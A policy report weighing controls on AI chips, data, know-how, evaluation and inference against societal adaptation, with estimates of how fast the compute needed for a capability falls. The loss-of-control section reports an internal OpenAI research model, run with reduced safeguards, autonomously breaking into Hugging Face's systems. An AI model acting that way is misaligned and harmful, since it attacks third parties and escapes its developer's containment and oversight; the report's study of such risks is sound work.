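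In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor, criticized how officials set export limits on computer speed. It found that the administration had raised the limits because officials believed the computers had become too widespread to control. The administration had never clearly explained which security interests the limits protected at each speed.

The computer industry made its own version of the substitution argument, warning that lost sales would go to foreign firms, which would invest the profits in research and might overtake American firms. McLoughlin and Fergusson observed that China bought only about 3 percent of American computer exports in 2004, so the immediate loss was small.

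The comparison with AI holds in several respects. A fixed threshold went out of date within a few years, and users could combine permitted machines to exceed it, much as developers may learn to train a model across many small clusters. Officials also kept changing the threshold without deciding which capability they wanted to deny.

But the 1990s limits covered machines built from the same mass-produced processors as office computers, so strict enforcement would have disrupted ordinary trade. AI chips are specialised and come from far fewer factories, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a government can restrict them for longer without affecting most computer buyers. AI is harder to control in another respect, because better algorithms can weaken a threshold even without faster chips. The 1990s limits became outdated because hardware improved.

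The repeated increases also don't prove that the controls failed to preserve a lead. The 2002 limit equals 0.19 trillion operations a second, and by January 2005 IBM's fastest supercomputer ran at 92 trillion. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is several hundredfold. The government stopped trying to deny other countries the computing speeds of the mid-1990s. Those speeds alone were not enough to simulate a nuclear explosion, which also takes data and software from real tests that only a few countries have carried out. An open-weight AI model has no such second barrier, because whoever downloads it also gets what it learned in training.

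## The case for other points of control, and the case for relying on none

Supporters and critics of hardware control argue mostly about chips. Others want to restrict something that may stay scarce after chips stop mattering, such as training data, know-how, evaluation or the computing needed for mass use. Another group expects every restriction to fail eventually and wants governments to use the time before then to build defences.

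*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm such as a break-in, and wider damage follows. Controls on chips, data and know-how act on the first step. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, acts on the last three and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

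### Four alternatives to chips

The case for controlling data is that a model can't pass on what it never learned. Developers can leave hazardous virology out of the training set, or try to remove it from the model afterwards through unlearning, a technique Li and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2024. Bernardi and colleagues count unlearning among the safeguards that are harder to undo, but warn that it also takes knowledge away from students and from scientists who fight disease. The omitted facts remain on the internet, where another developer can collect them.

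Know-how looks controllable because few people have it. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research for this reason, and Dario Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation would protect the same knowledge from copying. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, pointing out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that many organisations already share their complete code, data and training methods.

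Evaluation measures capability directly, so it can detect a dangerous model even if that model used little compute. Shevlane and colleagues set out a programme of such tests in 2023, and Amodei wants to make testing mandatory. Testing became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and then lifted the ban at the end of June. Lawfare called for standard ways to evaluate open-source models in particular. But testing only restrains developers who submit to it and accept the result, and a foreign laboratory or a thief may do neither.

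The argument for controlling inference is that mass use still needs data centres. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer's compute limits how many copies of a model it can run, so a government that oversees large clusters could quickly shut down a harmful large-scale deployment. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. Controlling inference could matter a lot between states, where the side with more chips can run more copies. It does little to prevent a single attack, which may need very little compute. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that running the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro for one long attempt against a simulated network cost about $1.19.

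Data and know-how are easier to copy than chips, and evaluation depends on cooperation. Controls on large-scale inference are harder to evade, but only because such inference needs a lot of chips, so governments would still have to control hardware.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to controls on models because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. An attacker might scan social media for a company's employees, pick those who share a lot of personal information, and ask a model for a persuasive email to each. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to distinguish phishing from marketing. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, with email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and trained staff. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly argues that hardening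 and monitoring deployed systems matters more than whether adversaries can ever obtain compute. The argument about missing context is weaker when the request itself reveals the purpose, as with a request for help making a known pathogen.

### Using the time to build defences

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, makes the best-known case against trying to indefinitely stop the spread of dangerous capabilities. Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets", much like the distinction between holding a lead and denying a fixed capability. She thinks chip export controls can realistically limit who can build world-class clusters, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling, until inspectors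 have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead proposes making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast that AI will have a dangerous capability and the point when that capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by delaying open release, which she supports for limited periods, or by forecasting the capability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological tasks.

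Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation is brittle because a society that relies on keeping models scarce is exposed all at once when someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. Scarcity also leaves many applications dependent on the same few models and their flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most.

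The defences they and others propose fall into four main groups:

- **Patched software.** Defenders can search their own code for flaws before attackers do. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have outperformed people at this for years. Anyone could download them, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems.
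- **Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. This works wherever the attacker got the instructions, because a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill.
- **Protection of infrastructure.** Hospitals and power companies can divide their networks so that an intruder can't move through all of them, keep backups offline, and practise restarting after an attack.
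- **Early warning.** Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require the largest developers, which usually discover a dangerous capability first, to share what they find. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, have already invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

### Whether attack outruns defence

The main objection is that attackers may gain more from AI than defenders, or gain sooner. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that a defender has to build and test a patch for a flaw, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a weapon. If AI speeds up only some of these steps, and does so equally for both sides, the defender gains less overall because of its extra steps.

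*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which attacks multiply until defenders discover and patch the flaw. Defenders contain the attacks only if both discovery and patching outpace the attackers' growth.

| | Attackers' net growth rate | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Expected number of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
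| Both sides' capability doubled | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |

Doubling the attackers' capability more than triples their net growth, because their growth before losses doubles while their losses stay the same. If the net rate of 0.15 were 0.40 minus losses of 0.25, doubling the 0.40 would give 0.55. Patching is now easily fast enough, but discovery has fallen behind. The result depends on the starting values, so it shows only that equal gains can favour attackers.

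The best evidence on the other side comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of large American firms for defensive work before others could use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Over about six months, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70 percent.

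This is encouraging, but the firms may not have suffered fewer attacks. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share may have fallen partly because the total grew. Mosk interprets the pattern as a sign that defenders found flaws before attackers did.

Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* is less optimistic, and argues that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Both accounts may be right. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, and a study of published flaws can't count those. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches. And these firms have some of the best security teams in the world, unlike the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

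Biology looks worse for defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite a study finding that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. They also found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

Money and political will are also problems for resilience. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, at which the American government has a poor record. Restricting a few companies is easier, but the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that doing so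 may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

### When a developer loses control of its own system

Toner says her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They call catastrophic loss of control speculative and argue that stronger cybersecurity and infrastructure would protect against misaligned systems as well as human attackers.

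An incident in July 2026 supports part of each view. An autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Better security at the target helps against such an intruder. But the model was available only inside OpenAI, so outside defenders had no time to study it and prepare. An adaptation buffer depends on the first developer keeping its system contained until others are ready.

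Pilz and colleagues warn that even if the leading developers recognise that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and decline to deploy it, rising efficiency will eventually let others build one. Downstream defences may reduce the damage, but if a single such model could cause a catastrophe, governments would still need a way to stop anyone from building one.

### How long a delay has to be

Many advocates of the two views already combine them. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, says that preparation must reinforce AI governance, not replace it. A combined policy needs estimates of how many months of delay a control provides and which defences people can finish in that time.

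Commey puts this as a race. Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders now and to everyone after a window of τ years. The head start is useful only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and adversaries succeed at a rate of λ, both at random, the probability of this is

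μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, which means that adversaries take a little over a year on average, the formula gives:

| Average time to deploy protection | Six-month window | Twelve-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 80% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% |

If the window and the deployment time are both six months, doubling the window raises the chance of success from 52 to 64 percent, while halving the deployment time raises it to 74 percent. So money spent on faster patching may achieve more than a longer restriction. But the adversaries' rate is a guess and could be too low. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If adversaries needed five and a half months on average, the chance of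 success with six months for both would fall from 52 to 42 percent.

A delay of that length suits some defences much better than others. Glasswing suggests that large software companies can find and fix many flaws within six months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every user of business software to harden its defences in the next few months, which is much more ambitious because so many organisations are involved. Measures that need new laws or changes in public habits can take far longer. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. Governments would have to start on such measures well before the dangerous model exists, or find a control that lasts for years.

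A restriction can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's model, adversaries gain an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. During the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran on their own machines. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise deploy them. He also recommends reviewing the decision if defenders miss those milestones or a new foreign model makes the restriction pointless.

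## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How long any control on compute can delay an actor depends mostly on catch-up efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold per year. An actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute would wait about ten years at the slow end of that range and about one year at the fast end. Researchers disagree this much partly because the data are poor and partly because they use the same name for different measures.

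### The threefold estimate

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, by Ho, Besiroglu and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell 2.7-fold each year. Earlier research on image recognition found that compute halved at nearly the same pace, every 9 months.

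The team estimated how well a model should perform given its size and the amount of training data, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. With this method, any error in the rest of the equation ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress. For instance, the team assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, later called this assumption clearly false in an essay for Epoch AI, and cited a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The study also leaves out post-training, where developers have since made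 some of their largest gains.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Developers solve most tests within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, C. They then related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

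exp(Δb / k)

The team estimated k from Meta's Llama models because each generation comes in several sizes that share a training recipe. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. This result is sensitive to small changes in k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall a year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold fall, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Including only the models with the best methods at each date raises the central estimate to ninefold a year.

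Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method and got much higher numbers. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, compared models from 2023 to 2025 on a published index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted mean of the lines, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

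Unlike Ho and his coauthors, Scher keeps distilled models in the data, which makes sense for catch-up efficiency because anyone trying to catch up will learn from better models if they can. But each line rests on only a handful of models, and one line falls 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an example of how such extreme rates arise. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would be 5¹², or 240-million-fold, a year, but this one drop only shows that xAI had used far more compute than it needed. Scher's main result doesn't depend on such cases. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics thought wasteful, the median stays at 16 and the weighted mean falls to 44.

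Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models for the kinds of task in the index, and some of its tests didn't exist when older models came out. Test questions also leak into training data over time. These effects make newer models look more efficient than they would on an unfamiliar problem, such as planning a real attack.

Newer models also use more compute after training, when they answer questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, a model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run even though it is smaller, which offsets part of the saving in training. The extra compute would matter to a state that wants to run millions of copies,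 but might not matter to an attacker who needs only a few answers.

The gain from reasoning models may also be a one-off. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that it was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tests. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain multiplies each year's rate by about three, so a 16-fold annual rate would be about 5-fold without it. Further jumps may come, but two years of data can't show how often.

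After reviewing all these estimates, Epoch AI puts progress at about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one because the objections to the 60-fold figure are serious and the threefold figure omits much of what developers now do.

### The average developer and the best one

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask whose efficiency is being measured. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. They separated the effect of more compute from progress that all developers shared, from lasting differences between companies, and from the quirks of individual models. Their results imply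 very different yearly rates (the conversions to yearly rates are approximate):

| Measure | Fall in compute over the period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers | 7.5-fold | 3- to 4-fold |
| Smallest model from a major developer to reach a low fixed score | 50-fold | 6- to 7-fold |
| Smallest model from any developer to reach that score | about 8,000-fold | 60- to 90-fold |

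The same data can support a figure near 3 or one near 60. A government trying to deny a capability to everyone outside a small group has to worry about the most efficient outsider rather than the average developer. However, the 8,000-fold figure is for a score of only 15 percent after correcting for lucky guesses. A small model tuned for exam questions can reach that score without being much use for anything else. Efficiency also varies within a single company. After allowing for size and release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

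Efficiency mattered much less at the frontier. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. This supports the argument that chips help developers hold a lead, even though they do little to keep last year's capabilities scarce.

### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates so far assume that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the components of a small Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the design that the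 Transformer replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew. To reach a fairly easy error target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and for a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old design and C^(−β) with the new one, where C is compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the saving is proportional to

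C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If β is a quarter larger than α, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 5.6.

One other change behaved like this. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and in 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that the rule gave large models too little data. Correcting it hardly matters for a small model, but saves 3.7-fold at the budgets of 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at that scale, measured in logarithms. Their totals for 2012 to 2023 depend heavily on the size of the training run:

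| Training compute | Total gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP, tested changes only | 7.9-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP, with published estimates for better data and other untested changes | 76-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP, without better data | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, without better data | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

At the smallest scales, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, which gained about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law. These results also change what the threefold estimate means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which the Transformer saves ten times as much compute at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, with no new inventions in between. The usual methods would still record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though developers had only bought more chips. The essay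 estimates that real improvements to the core method since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.

If this pattern continues, small developers will gain far less from new algorithms than large ones, and a fixed capability will stay out of their reach for longer than the threefold rate implies. Large developers would also extend their lead, because better algorithms would multiply their compute by a larger factor. The ratio of their effective compute to that of small developers would grow even if nobody bought more chips.

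But "small" in these experiments means 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 25 seconds at 40 percent of full speed. The gains reach 3,360-fold at around 10²² FLOP, which MIRI's treaty team expects 16 H100s to reach in about a week. A group with a dozen or so good chips can therefore already use most of these improvements. To protect against such a group, future improvements would have to help mainly at still larger scales. No one has tested whether they will, and the 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets they were used to describe.

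### How much of the gain comes from better data

Epoch AI also doubts that algorithms alone can explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may explain most of the gain, drawing on Millidge (2025). *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data included large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks. Llama 2 is probably better on subjects that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

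Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better datasets from that of better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the same change in recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the two reduced the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, about half the threefold estimate and far below Scher's.

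Their experiment leaves out post-training, synthetic data, material that companies pay experts to write, and any improvement that helps only at large scale. It also used fairly easy tests. A comparison of costs over a longer period gives a similar result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* notes that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. The essay roughly guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this, better data for 8-fold, better learning methods for 5-fold and better use of the chips for 2.5-fold. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost would have fallen by a little under twofold a year.

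Better data may help small developers more than large ones, whereas Gundlach and his coauthors found that the Transformer helps large ones more. Patel and Han reason that a small model has too little capacity to waste on junk, while a very large model can train on almost everything and still learn what is useful. Heavy filtering may even hurt a large model by leaving too little text to train on. If better data does favor small developers, public datasets offset part of their disadvantage in algorithms. Unlike improvements that depend on scale, better data could also explain why models kept improving during a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little.

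### Whether limiting compute slows the search for better algorithms

Restricting chips may only partly slow the discovery of methods that make chips less necessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total operations and hardware used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a full model.

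MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the size of a cluster of eight, which helps explain why the treaty also restricts research. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states have enough hardware for the experiments.

His estimates cover only the successful experiments that researchers published. They leave out failures, later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed laboratories discovered but didn't publish. The requirements are also rising. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold. If those trends last until 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and a limit that barely mattered in the past will start to have an effect.

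Counting innovations also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. It puts the Transformer and mixture of experts in the large-scale group, and layer normalisation, which keeps training stable, in the other. In tests on two sizes of a small language model, the advances that help at any scale together cut compute needs by up to 3.5-fold. The large-scale advances made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. The team concludes that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop it.

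This suggests that a compute limit would hide some of the most valuable ideas from researchers working under it. Gundlach and colleagues make this argument, and the Chinchilla correction fits it, because the mistake in the older rule did little harm until models became large. The Transformer fits less well. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Someone could therefore still have invented the most important algorithm of the period under a strict limit, although they might not have learned how valuable it was.

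*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-lasting limit on compute might also lead researchers to concentrate on getting more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. This may not matter much for holding a lead, because the leader can copy whatever the researchers publish, but it would make a capability harder to deny to small actors, who need methods designed for small clusters.

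### What AI agents may do to the rate

All these measurements describe a period when people did most of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how much coding agents now speed up the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rates without human help rose quickly between March and October:

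| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

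Finishing more tasks doesn't speed up discovery proportionally, because researchers still have to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them. But if research did go twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains in catch-up efficiency, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. A hundredfold compute gap would then last one year instead of two.

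Progress could also speed itself up, with better models doing better research. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if efficiency more than doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it less than doubles, the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall both above and below this threshold. Epoch AI leans toward thinking a runaway acceleration won't happen, because many gains appear only when training runs grow, and AI agents can't get around a shortage of chips. Data may be less of a constraint. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow such an acceleration without stopping it. Much of the past work on datasets was also simple trial and error (filter the text one way, train a model, compare), which agents could do in bulk.

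Few organisations can afford the chips needed to run AI research agents, so automated research should first help the developers with the most compute and widen their lead. It could weaken a chokepoint on a fixed capability later, once those developers publish their methods or outsiders copy them.

### Which rate to use for which aim

A policy meant to deny others a fixed capability should be based on how fast the best outside developer can catch up, including through post-training and distillation. The threefold estimate is too slow because it omits gains from those two methods, and the 60-fold estimate is probably too fast because it treats skill at benchmarks as real ability. A 10- to 16-fold rate is sensible for planning. For the most dangerous capabilities, where a single mistake could be catastrophic, governments should also check whether their plans would still work at a 60-fold rate.

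When the aim is to hold a lead, the catch-up rate matters mainly because it affects how far behind the rival is in time. The table below gives the wait for a small actor that has a hundredth of the necessary compute and whose compute doesn't grow (G = 100, h = 1). It also gives the delay for a rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute when both sides' compute grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Wait for the small actor | Delay for the rival |
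|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and others | 4.2 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 7 months |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted mean | 1.1 years | 5 months |

The small actor's wait varies by a factor of almost four, but the rival's delay varies by only about two, because growth in compute also helps the rival catch up. At a tenfold rate, the rival's delay is seven months, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate in July that the American lead was six to nine months. The tenfold rate already includes some distillation, so subtracting a further allowance for copying would count some of it twice.

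A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment would do most to settle the dispute. Researchers would train models with the methods and data of successive years at several scales up to about 10²² FLOP, post-train them, and compare them on unpublished tests of dangerous skills with a fixed inference budget. They would separately record any compute used for a teacher model. Forty-nine runs of 10²² FLOP, one for each combination of seven recipes and seven datasets, would take about a sixth of the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. The results would show whether small actors gain less and whether benchmark scores exaggerate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Figures from the large developers on their post-training compute would also help, since almost none are public.

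Evidence as of December 2026 suggests that a small actor with a hundredth of the compute needed for a capability that first appears now could not reach it until the second half of 2028. Epoch AI's interval, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, would put the date anywhere between early 2028 and the middle of 2033. The actor could get the capability immediately if the model's weights were published or stolen. Even as algorithms improve, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay roughly seven months behind for as long as that gap in chips lasts.

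## How long access to advanced chips can be restricted

American export controls are meant to preserve the gap in compute between the United States and China. Chinese developers get around them by smuggling chips, renting chips in other countries and buying chips made in China. Smuggling and renting supplied about half of China's AI compute in 2026, so strict enforcement could roughly double the gap. By 2030, Chinese chip production will probably affect the gap more than enforcement does.

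### What makes an AI chip hard to replace

A company that loses access to Nvidia's chips has to replace a processor design, a factory that can make it, fast memory, packaging and software. Nearly all the leading suppliers are in the United States or allied countries.

| What an AI chip needs | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba |
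| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Several domestic firms |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA (United States) | Huawei's CANN |

Washington can restrict foreign factories too, because American law claims authority over chips that anyone makes with American technology.

Fabrication is China's main weakness. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about a seventh that of the current B300. Huawei can make its chips bigger, but this raises costs and produces more defects. It also plans to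 stack layers of processor, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with better layers.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor. Running a large model requires constantly moving data between the two, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Packaging connects the memory to the processor through thousands of fine connections. China could therefore make plenty of processors and still be short of AI chips if it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory or packaging capacity.

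Software matters because developers have written most of their code for Nvidia's CUDA, and because training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 weaker chips, but chips that are far apart communicate more slowly, so its software has to choose carefully which chips do which work.

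*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models. Efficient methods partly explain the difference. Chinese developers have also had far more Nvidia chips than export controls were supposed to allow.

### American chip controls since 2022

The rules of October 2022 defined a controlled chip partly by the speed of its connections to other chips, and Nvidia's H800 stayed under that limit. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the strictest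 category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. An H100 scores about 16,000. The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

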